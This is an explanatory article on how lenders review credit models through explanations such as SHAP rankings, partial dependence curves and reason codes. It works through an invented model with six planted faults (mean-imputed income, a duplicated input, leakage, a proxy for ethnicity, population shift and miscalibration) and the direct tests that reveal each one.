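# Practitioners' confidence in deploying a credit model after inspecting its explanations, and whether it is warranted

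## The decision to deploy a credit model and what reviewers see

A credit model is a statistical or machine-learning model that estimates how likely a borrower is to default, which many lenders define as falling 90 days behind on payments. Banks, card issuers and online lenders use these estimates to decide who gets a loan, and often at what price. Before a new model goes live, reviewers inside the lender read accuracy tables and documentation. Many also inspect explanations, which describe how the model uses its inputs, such as a ranking of inputs by influence, a curve of predicted risk against income, or a list of reasons for one applicant's score. The review leaves them more or less confident that the model is fit for use. Researchers can test whether this confidence is warranted, for example by deliberately putting faults into a model and counting how many the reviewers find.

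### From a probability to a loan

The standard credit model is logistic regression. It multiplies each input (income, debt, number of missed payments) by a coefficient, adds the results into a total $z$, and converts the total into a probability of default, $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The total is the log-odds of default, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, so one more unit of an input with coefficient $\beta$ multiplies the odds of default by $e^{\beta}$. According to *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (Schwartz, Wang and Fang, 2025), logistic regression and its relatives still dominate credit modelling, mainly because people can read them. Newer models such as XGBoost also produce a probability, but they calculate it by adding up the outputs of many small decision trees, each of which may combine several inputs. They often predict better, but they have too many trees for a person to read.

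A lender turns a predicted probability of default into a decision by setting a cut-off. Suppose it earns €20 on each loan that is repaid and loses €80 on each that defaults. At a default probability of 20%, the expected gains and losses cancel (0.8 × 20 = 0.2 × 80), so it approves applicants below 20% and refuses those above. Some lenders instead use a score that is higher for safer borrowers. *Risk, Data, Alignment* (Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi, 2026) recounts an American case from an earlier ethnography by Passi and Jackson, in which a data science team selected borrowers with damaged or thin credit histories for financing if their score was above 500.

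The cut-off matters to anyone looking for faults in the model because it determines which errors change the lending decision. Under a 20% cut-off, an error that raises an applicant's predicted risk from 15% to 18% has no effect unless the lender also prices by risk, but one that raises it from 19% to 21% turns an approval into a refusal.

Estimates of how many lenders have gone beyond the traditional models vary widely by source. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts common rules for banks in the EU, reports in *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) that 92% of EU banks deploy AI of some kind. It lists credit scoring among the uses but gives no separate share for it. Schwartz and colleagues quote an EBA figure of 54.12% for credit scoring as of November 2024.

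Figures from the European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the euro area's largest banks, suggest a much smaller share. The ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) covers 13 banks, 10 of which used AI for credit scoring. It reports that those 10 make up about 67% of the large banks that reported such a use in production, which implies a total of roughly 15. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025), a newsletter article on the same workshops, reports that 110 large banks submitted data for 2024. If both counts cover the same set of banks, the share is about 14%. The article also notes that it is unsettled whether logistic regression counts as AI under the EU's AI Act. A survey that counts it would include most ordinary scorecards, which are logistic regressions laid out as tables of points. This might explain much of the gap between 14% and 54%, though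 neither authority offers that explanation.

### Who approves the model

Approving a credit model determines how the lender will treat every later applicant, whereas a loan officer reviewing one applicant can override only that applicant's score. Different people usually make these two decisions.

In a typical bank, the developer builds the model and makes the case for it, and an independent validator looks for faults. The business owner, such as the head of consumer lending, wants the model in use and is accountable for the results. A committee hears from all three and approves the model, rejects it, or sends it back with conditions. Some banks in the ECB's sample have set up committees specifically for AI, and some have given named staff the right to approve or veto a use of AI. These staff work either in the business units that own the risk or in the risk and compliance functions that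 check those units. The ECB adds that nobody has yet measured how well these arrangements work.

*Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) sorts the people involved with a model by what they do with it. Builders develop and test it. Breakers (domain experts, product managers, auditors) know the business or the law well enough to say when the model isn't working as it should, often without knowing much machine learning. Consumers act on its output, as a bank representative does when telling a customer why a loan was refused. One person can have more than one of these roles.

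The committee that votes on a credit model may never study a chart of its explanations closely. A principal data scientist in banking told Hong and colleagues that he gave the internal audit, legal and fair-lending teams plots and other material so that they could "carry that up the chain". Some of the committee's confidence therefore rests on what somebody else believed after looking at an explanation. The standard for "good enough" is not purely technical either. Mwesigwa and colleagues, who spent nine months of 2025 among lenders, telecoms firms and startups in Nairobi, describe practitioners there negotiating model performance by political as well as technical means.

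For many loans, this review is also the last human check before the model starts refusing applicants. Most of the ECB's banks describe AI as supporting a human decision, but the process for small retail loans is often fully automatic. In some banks, the "human in the loop" only explains the decision to customers who ask.

### The kinds of explanation

A global feature ranking orders inputs by their influence across the whole model. XGBoost provides several. "Gain" measures how much the trees' splits on an input improved the fit, "cover" reflects how many training cases those splits affected, and "frequency" counts the splits. An input can rank high on one and low on another. None of the three shows direction, as Schwartz and colleagues point out, so a model that treated missed payments as a good sign could produce the same ranking as one that treated them as a bad sign.

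A curve for a single input shows whether predicted risk rises or falls as that input changes. The common version is a partial dependence plot. To draw one for income, the software sets every applicant's income to €20,000 and averages the model's predictions, then does the same at €25,000 and so on up the scale. The reviewer can then see whether predicted risk falls as income rises and whether it jumps unexpectedly at any point. Because the curve is an average, it can hide groups of applicants for whom predicted risk changes differently with income.

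A local attribution chart concerns a single applicant. Each bar shows one input's attribution, the part of the prediction that the method assigns to that input. Bars on one side show inputs that raise the predicted risk, and bars on the other side show inputs that lower it. Reason codes put the largest bars into words ("recent missed payments", "high debt relative to income"), and lenders can reuse them to explain a refusal to the customer. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, built a review screen that gives a fair idea of what an analyst sees: the model's score and its percentile, a bar chart of attributions, and reason codes derived from the same attributions. They built it mainly to study fraud analysts, though two of their five datasets concern credit. Because the chart and the codes on such a screen come from the same attributions, agreement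 between them gives a reviewer no additional evidence.

Some lenders add a counterfactual, which states the smallest change that would have reversed the decision, such as an income €5,000 higher.

What any of these outputs is worth depends on where it comes from. In a glassbox model, the reviewer reads the model's own structure. A scorecard is one example and a generalized additive model (GAM) is another. The GAM has the form

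$$g(E[Y]) = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_d(x_d),$$

where $g$ is a link function (for default, the log-odds) and each $f_j$ is a curve for one input. Explainable Boosting Machines, a recent kind of GAM, learn each curve from many tiny trees, store it, and look up the stored values whenever they make a prediction. A bump in the income curve is therefore a bump in the model, and it will affect every applicant with that income. Some versions add terms for pairs of inputs, which a reviewer can view as heat maps.

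A post-hoc explanation comes from running a separate method on a finished model, usually one too complex to read. SHAP, the most widely used family of such methods, uses a rule from game theory to attribute a model's prediction to its inputs. A bump in a curve of these attributions may come from the model or from the method, and different methods can give different explanations of the same model.

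Hong and colleagues observe that a glassbox model, such as a linear model, is still hard to understand when it has a great many variables. Schwartz and colleagues try to solve this by using SHAP to pick the strongest inputs to an XGBoost model, then training a glassbox model on only those. On loan data from the American platform Lending Club, they cut the number of inputs by 88.5%, to 10, with performance comparable to the full XGBoost model. The result comes from one dataset, but it suggests that a lender should ask for evidence before accepting that it needs an unreadable model.

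### How a Shapley value divides a prediction

The rule behind SHAP is the Shapley value, which game theorists devised to share out a joint gain among the players who produced it. In a credit model the players are the inputs, and the gain is the difference between this applicant's prediction and the average one. The attribution of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

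$F$ is the set of all $d$ inputs, and $S$ runs over every subset that leaves out input $i$. $v(S)$ is the model's average output when the inputs in $S$ have this applicant's values and the method fills in the rest from some background population. The bracket is the change in that average when input $i$ is added to $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$. An input's attribution is therefore the average change it makes to the prediction, over every order in which the applicant's values could be filled in.

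A credit model with two inputs, debt and missed payments, illustrates how Shapley values work. For one applicant, the average prediction is a 10% default rate when neither input is known, 16% when only debt is known, and 20% when only missed payments are known. With both known, the prediction is 30%. Adding debt first raises the prediction by 6 points, from 10% to 16%. Adding it after missed payments raises the prediction by 10 points, from 20% to 30%. Debt's attribution is the average of these two increases, 8 points. Missed payments add 10 points when added first and 14 when added second, so their attribution is 12 points. Shapley values always sum to the difference between the applicant's prediction and the average prediction, which here is 20 points.

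Removing the information on missed payments would lower the prediction from 30% to 16%, a drop of 14 points rather than 12. If the applicant had paid on time, the prediction would be different again, and reviewers can find it only by running the model on that changed file.

The scale of an explanation can also mislead reviewers. Debt alone adds 6 percentage points to the applicant's predicted risk of default and missed payments alone add 10, but together they add 20. The four extra points come entirely from converting odds into percentages. Debt multiplies the odds of default by 12/7 whether or not the file shows missed payments, and missed payments multiply them by 9/4 whether or not it shows debt, so the numbers fit a logistic regression with no interaction. A reviewer who sees only the percentages could easily conclude that the model treats the combination as especially dangerous. SHAP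 software for boosted trees often reports log-odds by default, so a reviewer has to check the axis before reading a bar as percentage points.

The exact calculation needs $v(S)$ for all $2^d$ subsets, or about a million for 20 inputs. SHAP software therefore uses shortcuts, the fastest of which uses the structure of tree models. The background population is also a choice. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compare eight versions of the formula that fill in the missing inputs differently, and all eight count as Shapley values.

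### How organisations say they use explanations

Two interview studies from 2020 remain useful as history because they were done as these methods were becoming part of ordinary model review. One of them, *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020), reports interviews with about 50 people at some 30 organisations. About 20 were data scientists who did not yet use explanations, and the other 30 or so described how their organisations had used them. Explanations of single predictions went mostly to engineers and data scientists, who used them to check models before deployment, and customers rarely saw them.

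In a credit case reported by Bhatt and colleagues, Organization A, a company that supplied explanations to financial institutions, described its routine. Data scientists trained a model to the accuracy they wanted, risk analysts ran stress tests, and decision-makers looked over the outputs. Before launch, the risk analysts reviewed Shapley explanations to make sure that the model used "the same features that a human would for the same task". This check will catch a model that relies on an absurd feature. But it will also count against a model that has found a real, unfamiliar pattern, and it will pass one that uses the expected features in a subtly wrong way.

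None of the interviewees reported deploying global explanations, though Organization A hoped to start averaging its Shapley values to give risk analysts a view of the whole model. Hong and colleagues report somewhat different practices from 22 interviews at 20 companies, five of them with people in banking or finance. Builders often ranked inputs by importance to test whether a model was plausible, and shared the rankings with colleagues. The two groups of interviewees may have meant different things by "deploying". One consultant in the second study found the top-ranked inputs banal and thought the ranking became interesting at the fifth or sixth, which a reviewer who checks only the leading inputs would miss.

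Hong and colleagues also found that practitioners used explanations to build trust, a purpose that has little to do with finding faults. Nearly all their interviewees wanted to gain trust in a model, and many said that persuading colleagues often came first. The banking data scientist with the plots said that winning the trust of audit and compliance gave his team lighter monitoring and more freedom to choose models. A few interviewees implied that simply having an explanation comforted people, as a sign of due diligence. Bhatt and colleagues similarly heard that explainability "sometimes" became a checkbox.

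These are small samples of people describing their own work, mostly outside credit. They show that explanations can raise confidence for reasons other than their content, but not how often this happens. More recent evidence from banks is more limited on this point. Most of the banks in the ECB's workshops told supervisors they could explain in detail how their systems reach decisions, but the ECB found that the banks had no shared understanding of what explainability means.

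### Four judgements, and what makes confidence warranted

A reviewer who says that a model "looks fine" may mean any of four things. Suppose she is looking at the chart that shows 8 points for debt and 12 for missed payments.

She may mean that she can read the chart. That is, she knows that the bars start from the average applicant and add up to the prediction, and she knows their units. Knowing this doesn't imply any view of the model.

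She may mean that the explanation is reasonable because missed payments weigh more than debt, as they should. She is then comparing the chart with her own expectations. But an accurate explanation of a bad model ought to look unreasonable, since that is how she would notice the problem. Bhatt and colleagues report that many organisations regard a close match between the explanation and the expert's intuition as the key to success. An organisation can get that match by fixing the model, or by switching to an explanation method that produces fewer surprises. Organization A found that LIME, an older alternative to SHAP, gave explanations that did not fit human intuition. LIME is also known to be unstable, which is a sound reason to avoid it, but a mismatch with intuition is not a sound reason by itself.

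A reviewer is justified in finding the model reasonable only if the explanation is accurate and what she saw also holds for applicants she did not look at. A few local charts can't establish this by themselves.

Judging whether a credit model is ready to deploy depends on many things that never appear in an explanation, including whether its predicted probabilities will be accurate for next year's applicants, whether the lender may lawfully use each input, whether the live data will match the training data, and whether somebody will notice when the model goes wrong. A deployment rating is a reviewer's answer when researchers ask for this judgement on a scale.

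Studies often measure one of the four and then draw conclusions about another. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues were careful to ask participants separately whether the explanation was clear and how confident they were in their decision, and they also recorded whether the decision was correct. But participants judged individual cases, most of them outside credit, so the study provides no deployment rating. Anyone who applies its results to model approval has to justify doing so.

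Comparing what reviewers believe with what they achieve requires three more terms. A fault is a property of the data or the model that should stop or change the model's deployment. Actual detection is the share of known faults that a reviewer identifies, and it is easiest to measure with planted faults, which the researcher adds on purpose. Perceived detection is how well reviewers believe they understood the model or found its faults. A reviewer who finds 3 of 10 planted faults but thinks she found nearly all of them has an actual detection of 30% and a much higher perceived detection.

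A reviewer's confidence is warranted when it matches how often her approvals are right. If she approves 50 models, each with 90% confidence that it is fit for use, about 45 of them should be fit. If only 30 are, her confidence was too high, even if she read the charts well. A reviewer who finds few faults can still have warranted confidence if she knows how many she misses and adjusts her confidence to match. If 95 of every 100 models that reach the committee are sound, even a reviewer who finds no faults and approves every model with 95% confidence is right as often as she claims.

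## How to check a credit model by its explanations, fault by fault

A reviewer can check a credit model's explanations in four steps, from general to particular: the ranking of inputs, the curve for each input, individual applicants near the cut-off, and the reason codes those applicants would receive. These steps reveal some faults, but others don't affect the charts, so only a test on the data or on loan outcomes can show whether they are present.

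### A constructed model with six faults

In this invented example, a lender trains boosted trees on personal loans that its branches made between 2021 and 2023, about 6% of which defaulted within twelve months. The lender will refuse anyone with a predicted risk above 20%, and it plans to use the model on customers who arrive through a price-comparison website. The developer ranks the inputs by their share of total importance, where an input's importance is its average absolute SHAP value.

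| Input | Share of importance |
|---|---|
| Debt relative to income | 0.20 |
| Account reviews | 0.17 |
| Card utilisation | 0.15 |
| Card balance as a share of the limit | 0.15 |
| Missed payments in the past year | 0.13 |
| Income | 0.10 |
| District of residence | 0.06 |
| Time with employer | 0.04 |

The model has six faults:

- 15% of applicants left the income box blank, and the developer filled in the mean, €32,000.
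- Card utilisation and card balance as a share of the limit are the same number from two data feeds.
- "Account reviews" counts how often staff looked into an account, which they mostly do after a borrower has stopped paying.
- District of residence closely tracks membership of an ethnic minority.
- The website's customers differ from the branches' customers.
- To balance the training data, the developer kept every defaulter but only 37% of the borrowers who repaid, and never corrected the probabilities afterwards.

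*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people could notice problems like the mean-filled values, the duplicated input and the changed population. The researchers chose the problems by interviewing data scientists about those they meet at work. The model in the test predicted income rather than default.

### The ranking

Here the reviewer looks for an input near the top that shouldn't matter, an input near the bottom that should, and pairs of inputs that seem to measure the same thing. The table suggests that debt relative to income drives the model, as one would hope. Card use is not secondary, although the table makes it look that way, and the ranking isn't enough to conclude that district hardly matters.

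Card use is the strongest input in the model. The arithmetic is simplest if utilisation $u$ enters the log-odds in a straight line, as $\beta u$. An applicant's attribution for it is then $\beta(u-\bar{u})$, where $\bar{u}$ is the average utilisation. Suppose its share of importance is 0.30. The developer now adds the same column under another name, $u'$, and training divides the weight evenly:

$$\beta u \;\longrightarrow\; \tfrac{\beta}{2}u + \tfrac{\beta}{2}u'.$$

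Because $u'=u$, every prediction is the same as before. But each copy has half the old attribution for every applicant, so the 0.30 becomes 0.15 and 0.15, and debt relative to income ranks first at 0.20. Training can also divide the weight unevenly, so that one copy looks important and the other useless.

Duplicating an input can even raise the scores of the others. In *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance*, Catav, Ernst and colleagues (2020) used Shapley values to score three inputs in a toy problem by how much information they gave about the outcome. The inputs scored 0.65, 0.15 and 0.15. After the top input was duplicated three times, each of its four copies scored 0.15, while the other two inputs rose to 0.18 and led the ranking. The four copies' scores still added up to about 0.60.

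The obvious repair is to add the copies' attributions for each applicant, keeping their signs, before taking the average size. In the constructed model this gives back 0.30. But when *Towards Ground Truth Explainability on Tabular Data* (2020) added redundant inputs to a dataset and retrained a neural network, the summed attributions did not match those from the original network. Ranking families of related inputs is still better than ranking single columns. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) does this with HELOC, a public set of home-equity credit files from the American scoring company FICO, grouping 21 inputs into six families such as delinquency, file age and revolving burden. Two copies of utilisation would be in the same family.

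A reviewer should also be wary of small differences in rank. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (Lin and Wang, 2025) found that, for a credit card default model, how consistent SHAP results were from one run to the next depended on how important the input was. If two inputs swap places when the developer retrains the model, their order means little.

Account reviews rank second among the model's inputs, but a new applicant has no account to review. The input reflects a default that has already happened, which is leakage. An analyst could easily accept the ranking, because a customer whose account needed review does sound like a worse risk. Asking who records each highly ranked input, and when, is a useful habit.

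Leaks don't always rank high. *PaMIR* (Liashkov, Varshavskiy and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 19 public credit datasets, describes a loan book from the lending platform Bondora with 31 columns that the platform filled in after the outcome. An older screening rule dropped any column that had an AUC above 0.95 on its own, and it caught one of the 31. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Together, the other 30 columns predicted default with an AUC of 1.000, compared with 0.768 for the 46 inputs that the lender could have known at the time. A ranking spreads the importance of such a leak over the 30 columns, so each looks modest, much as it does with a duplicate.

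District has a small bar because the ranking averages the size of attributions over all applicants. Suppose living in one district adds 0.6 to the log-odds of default, and 10% of applicants live there. Residents get an attribution of 0.54 and everyone else gets −0.06, so the average size is only about 0.11. But living there multiplies a resident's odds of default by 1.8, which is enough to raise a predicted risk from 13% to 21% and turn an approval into a refusal.

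### Direction and shape

The reviewer should check the curves next, writing down which way each one ought to go before she looks at it. *Rethinking Log Odds* (2022) lists the expected directions for the HELOC data. Risk should rise with the number of credit inquiries in the last six months and fall with the age of the oldest account, while it may go either way with the total number of accounts. Similarly, *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (2020) reports that FICO required entrants to its modelling challenge to make predicted risk move in only one direction for some of the inputs.

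The check takes little effort and can find a fault that the usual statistics miss. *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk* (2026) gives the clearest demonstration, using a model of bladder cancer recurrence that had learned the relationship between tumour stage and risk backwards. Forcing the correct direction moved the AUC only from 0.718 to 0.723. Recalibrating the faulty model made its probabilities look fine but left the reversal in place. The SHAP importance charts didn't reveal it either, because their bars show size without sign, and tumour stage wasn't among the top ten inputs anyway. But the attributions for stage ran in opposite directions in the faulty and corrected models, with rank correlations of −0.85 and +0.88, so a plot of attribution against stage would have exposed the problem. A credit model could learn the effect of missed payments backwards in the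 same way, though the size of the effect may differ from this study's.

When two inputs are nearly the same, the curve for one of them can slope the wrong way even if the model has their combined effect right. Training can give one input too much weight and the other a negative weight that cancels the excess. The reviewer should look at their combined effect before she objects.

The next check after direction is the shape of the curve. In the constructed model, predicted risk falls as income rises, except for a narrow spike at €32,000. The spike comes from applicants who left the income box blank and were recorded at €32,000. They default more often than those who filled it in, so the model also assigns their higher risk to applicants who really earn €32,000. A reviewer could easily mistake the spike for a little noise in an otherwise sensible curve.

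The reviewer may miss the spike, depending on how the software draws the chart. A partial dependence plot with €5,000 steps evaluates the model at €30,000 and €35,000 and joins the two points with a straight line, so the spike at €32,000 doesn't appear. A plot with one dot per applicant would show a dense column of dots there. She should also ask for the number of applicants at each point along the curve, because a sharp peak in that count is often easier to spot than the bump in risk.

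Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*, found this pattern in intensive-care records. Their Explainable Boosting Machine predicted death partly from a measure of blood oxygen that was missing for 60% of patients, mostly because a doctor could see they were breathing well. Someone had filled the gaps with the mean, about 323. The curve for predicted risk therefore dropped sharply at 323, and any patient who truly measured 323 and was in danger would have looked safe. This barely reduced the model's overall accuracy, because its predictions were right for the 60%. Chen and colleagues also wrote a program to find such spikes at the mean, and it flagged 4 of 13 inputs, one with a spike too small for them to have noticed by eye.

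They find the absence of a spike fairly reassuring when missing values are filled in with the mean, since it suggests that people with missing values have about the same risk as people near the average. It is less reassuring with more elaborate methods, which estimate each missing value from the patient's other data. Those methods scattered the healthy patients over blood-oxygen values from 0 to 800, which lowered the predicted risk of many sick patients without creating a spike at any one value.

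Codes for missing values cause a related problem. The HELOC files use −7 and −8 as special values, and *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* notes that boosted trees can treat them as ordinary ordered numbers. If −7 stands for "no missed payments on file", a split at "fewer than 3 months since the last missed payment" groups these borrowers with those who missed a payment most recently, until a later split separates them. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) avoids this in its lending model by giving missing values a separate indicator, so their effect is visible on its own.

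Fine detail in a curve can also reveal a leak. In a set of loans backed by the US Small Business Administration, Liashkov and colleagues found that loans that ran their full course had recorded terms in multiples of 12 months, while defaulted loans usually did not. Loans with terms in multiples of 12 had a default rate of 3.6%, compared with 87.7% for all others. A month-by-month curve of default risk would dip sharply at 12, 24, 36 and so on, but smoothing would hide the dips and leave what looks like a plausible link between loan length and risk.

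### Applicants near the cut-off

With a cut-off of 20%, the reviewer learns most from files with predicted risks between about 15% and 25%, where a modest error changes the decision. Comparing an approved applicant with a refused one whose file is similar helps her find which input led to the different decisions. A standard attribution chart doesn't show this, because its bars measure differences from the average applicant, not from the cut-off. She can find the input by changing one at a time and rerunning the model.

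For example, an applicant's chart might show attributions, in log-odds, of +0.50 for debt relative to income, +0.25 for each of the two card inputs, and −0.20 for a good income. These total +0.80. Adding them to the base value of −2.0, which is the model's average output, gives log-odds of −1.2. This is a default risk of 23%, and the model refuses the loan. Each attribution makes sense, so a reviewer could easily conclude that the 23% does too.

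The developer kept only 37% of the borrowers who repaid, which multiplied the odds of default in the training data by 1/0.37, or about 2.7, and so added 1 to everyone's predicted log-odds. The applicant's log-odds should be −2.2, a risk of 10%. The lender gains €20 on a repaid loan and loses €80 on a default, so it would expect to make €10 on this loan (0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 80). Because of the same error, the lender refuses everyone whose true risk is between 8.4% and 20%.

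No attribution can reveal this, because the Shapley formula uses the average outputs $v(S)$ only in differences, $v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)$. Adding a constant $c$ to the log-odds adds $c$ to $v(S)$ for every $S$, and

$$\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})+c\bigr]-\bigl[v(S)+c\bigr]=v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S).$$

The constant cancels in every term, so every applicant's bars stay the same. Only the base value $v(\varnothing)$ changes, here from −3 to −2. This raises the corresponding default rate from 4.7% to 11.9%, although the change looks small on the log-odds scale.

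If the software reports percentage points instead, the bars do change. An input that adds 1 to the log-odds raises the predicted probability by 7 points starting from −3 and by 15 points starting from −2. But a reviewer who has only the faulty version has nothing to compare its somewhat taller bars with.

The same error can go unnoticed in a glassbox model. Software usually centres each curve of a generalized additive model on zero, as Chen and colleagues explain, and any shift in the overall level goes into the intercept $\beta_0$. A reviewer who looks only at the curves can therefore read them all correctly and still miss an error in the intercept.

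The reviewer can convert the base value from log-odds into a percentage and compare it with the lender's own default rate. This check is rough, because converting the average log-odds doesn't give exactly the average risk. But if the base value converts to 11.9% and the lender's borrowers default 6% of the time, the gap is large enough to stop the review.

### Reason codes

Last, the reviewer reads the reasons a refused applicant would receive and checks that each was true on the day of the application, raised the predicted risk, and doesn't repeat another reason in different words. The applicant above would get "high debt relative to income", "high card utilisation" and "high card balance relative to limit". The last two are the same fact, and the repetition may push a distinct reason off a list that holds only a few. An applicant who left the income box blank could receive a reason based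 on an income of €32,000 that they never stated.

Whether this step reveals leakage depends on whether the reviewer samples old loans or new applications. "Recent account reviews" will come up often among defaulters on old loans, but never among new applicants, because they all have zero reviews and the model lowers their predicted risk for it. The list of reasons for new applications therefore looks clean, even though the leaked input affects every score.

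Reason codes are most likely to mislead a reviewer about fairness, because a decision can be unfair even when the reasons given for it are accurate and sound lawful. None of the codes mentions ethnicity, since the model has no such input. "High card utilisation" can be true of every minority applicant who receives it, yet among applicants who would have repaid, the lender may still refuse minority applicants far more often than others. The codes don't reveal this because each describes a single refusal, and a difference in approval rates shows up only across thousands of decisions.

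### The tests that settle the matter

The following table shows how much explanations help the reviewer detect each fault in the constructed model, and which direct test determines whether the fault is present.

| Fault | What the explanation shows | What it cannot show | Direct test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing income filled with the mean | A spike at €32,000, if the chart is fine enough | The cause of the spike; the true incomes | Count applicants at exactly €32,000; retrain with an indicator for missing income |
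| Card utilisation entered twice | Two middling bars with similar curves | The full weight of the input | Correlate the columns; retrain without one copy, then without both |
| Account reviews recorded after default | A high rank for an input with a vague name | When staff entered the value | Compare timestamps with the application date; retrain without the input |
| District as a proxy for ethnicity | A small bar overall, a large one for some residents | Who lives there; approval rates by group | Compare approvals and repayment by group |
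| Changed borrower population | How the model uses its inputs | Whether the same inputs still mean the same risk | Freeze the model and score later loans with known outcomes |
| Wrong overall default level | The same attributions, with a shifted base value | Whether the base value is right | Calibration: compare predicted with observed default rates |

For a timestamp check, the reviewer needs the date on which each value entered the database, not just the column's name. Liashkov and colleagues remove any column that the lender could not have known when it scored the application. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) started with 151 columns from Lending Club and kept 23 as inputs, after dropping those with too many gaps and those that an investor could not have seen before funding the loan. The check also has to cover missing values. Liashkov and colleagues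 rejected one candidate dataset in which a score was missing exactly when the borrower had defaulted, so an empty cell revealed the default.

Retraining a model without a suspect input shows how much its accuracy depended on that input. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, did this with ten kinds of model that identified past heart attacks among 442,067 survey respondents. All ten had an AUC of about 0.89. Two of the 39 inputs, an earlier diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan, were likely to be consequences of the condition. Without them, every model's AUC fell by about 0.05, and all ten were within 0.005 of one another. Such a fall doesn't prove leakage, since removing a strong legitimate input would also reduce accuracy. Whether the input may stay depends on its timestamp,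 and the retrained model shows what accuracy the lender can expect.

Retraining without an input can mislead the developer if the data contains a duplicate of it. If the developer removes one copy of card utilisation, the retrained model uses the other instead, so accuracy doesn't change and card utilisation wrongly appears unimportant. *TempShap* (2026), a paper on time-series forecasting, describes this as the classic weakness of scores that remove one input at a time. The developer has to remove both copies to measure how much the input contributes to accuracy.

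Testing on later data takes the longest, because loans need time to default. The constructed model uses loans made up to December 2023 and a twelve-month definition of default, so the lender didn't know all the outcomes until December 2024. A fair test freezes the model, scores loans made from January 2025 onwards and follows each for a full year. Testing on loans from early 2024 would be unfair because the model was trained on outcomes that nobody knew when those loans were made. Liashkov and colleagues point out that a recent benchmark splits Lending Club loans at the start of 2016 without leaving a gap for outcomes to become known. That benchmark also keeps only finished loans, so its latest training loans include too many early defaults and early repayments.

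Explanations can show that a relationship has changed over time only if they let it differ from one period to another. *Distill-and-Compare* (2017) used readable models of Lending Club loans from 2007 to 2011 in which the effect of home ownership could vary with the year of the loan. Having a home mortgage raised the risk of default more in 2007 and 2008 than in later years. A single curve for home ownership would have hidden this difference by averaging over all five years. *The Challenger* (2025) leaves out Lending Club's loans from 2018 to 2020 because applications had dropped sharply and default rates were unstable, but a lender in such a period still has to score applicants. Testing a model on later data can also find little change. Bin Tareaf and colleagues' frozen models performed within 0.002 of their original AUC on the following year's survey.

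Even this test falls short in the constructed case, because the later customers it uses also came through branches. Until website loans have matured, the lender can use adversarial validation, which trains a second model to distinguish old applicants from new ones. If the model does this easily, the two populations differ. Adversarial validation doesn't show whether an income of €32,000 carries the same risk in both, so a small pilot with limited lending is a better test.

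Comparing outcomes by group takes a decision rule, a record or estimate of each applicant's group, and a measure. The usual one is the disparate-impact ratio. Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026), in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, write it as

$$DI(g)=\frac{\Pr[\hat{y}=1\mid A=g]}{\Pr[\hat{y}=1\mid A=g_{\mathrm{ref}}]},$$

where $A$ is the applicant's group and $g_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the group used for comparison. For a lending decision, $\hat{y}=1$ should mean approval. If the lender approves 60% of the reference group and 40% of group $g$, the ratio is 40/60, or 0.67. A reviewer has to check the coding, because credit datasets often use 1 for default. The same lender's refusal rates would give 60/40, or 1.5.

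Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, also reports a ratio of 0.67, for a real portfolio of 20,000 anonymised applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe. The study is a preprint from July 2026, and a peer-reviewed version has since appeared in *Risks*. A logistic regression produced this ratio for a disadvantaged ethnic and socioeconomic group even though its inputs included no sensitive attributes. Its equal-opportunity difference was −0.165, which on the usual definition means that, among people who would have repaid, approval was 16.5 percentage points less likely for that group. A neural network predicted default better, with an AUC of 0.792 against 0.734, but its ratio was worse, at 0.58.

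This evidence comes from only one lender, but it is direct evidence that a readable credit model with nothing objectionable on its list of inputs can produce very unequal results. Reweighting the training data raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered AUC by only about one point (0.011), so the model could be almost as accurate with less disparity. Many practitioners treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning, following a rule of thumb from American employment guidelines. But ACPR (2026), the French supervisor of banks and insurers, stresses in a discussion paper on fairness that a disparity need not amount to discrimination, and that deciding whether it does takes a judgement about norms and context.

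Deleting the proxy may not be enough either. When Bin Tareaf and colleagues removed sex from a fitted glassbox model, the gap between the shares of men's and women's heart attacks it detected shrank only from 12.8 percentage points to 4.3, because other inputs carried some of the same information. Time with employer or card use may likewise carry part of the pattern after the constructed lender drops district, so the lender has to repeat the comparison of groups after every such change.

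Calibration is the easiest of the tests to run. The reviewer sorts past applicants into, say, ten bands of predicted risk and compares the average prediction in each band with the share who defaulted. A model can rank applicants well and still fail this test, as *CredWise* (2026), a proposed credit-assessment system, also notes, because adding a constant to everyone's log-odds changes the predicted risks but not their order. Calibration errors can be large. When Bin Tareaf and colleagues gave rare heart-attack cases extra weight in training, which has much the same effect as discarding borrowers who repaid, predicted and observed risk differed by 23 to 29 percentage points on average. A standard recalibration reduced the difference to half a point or less without worsening the ranking.

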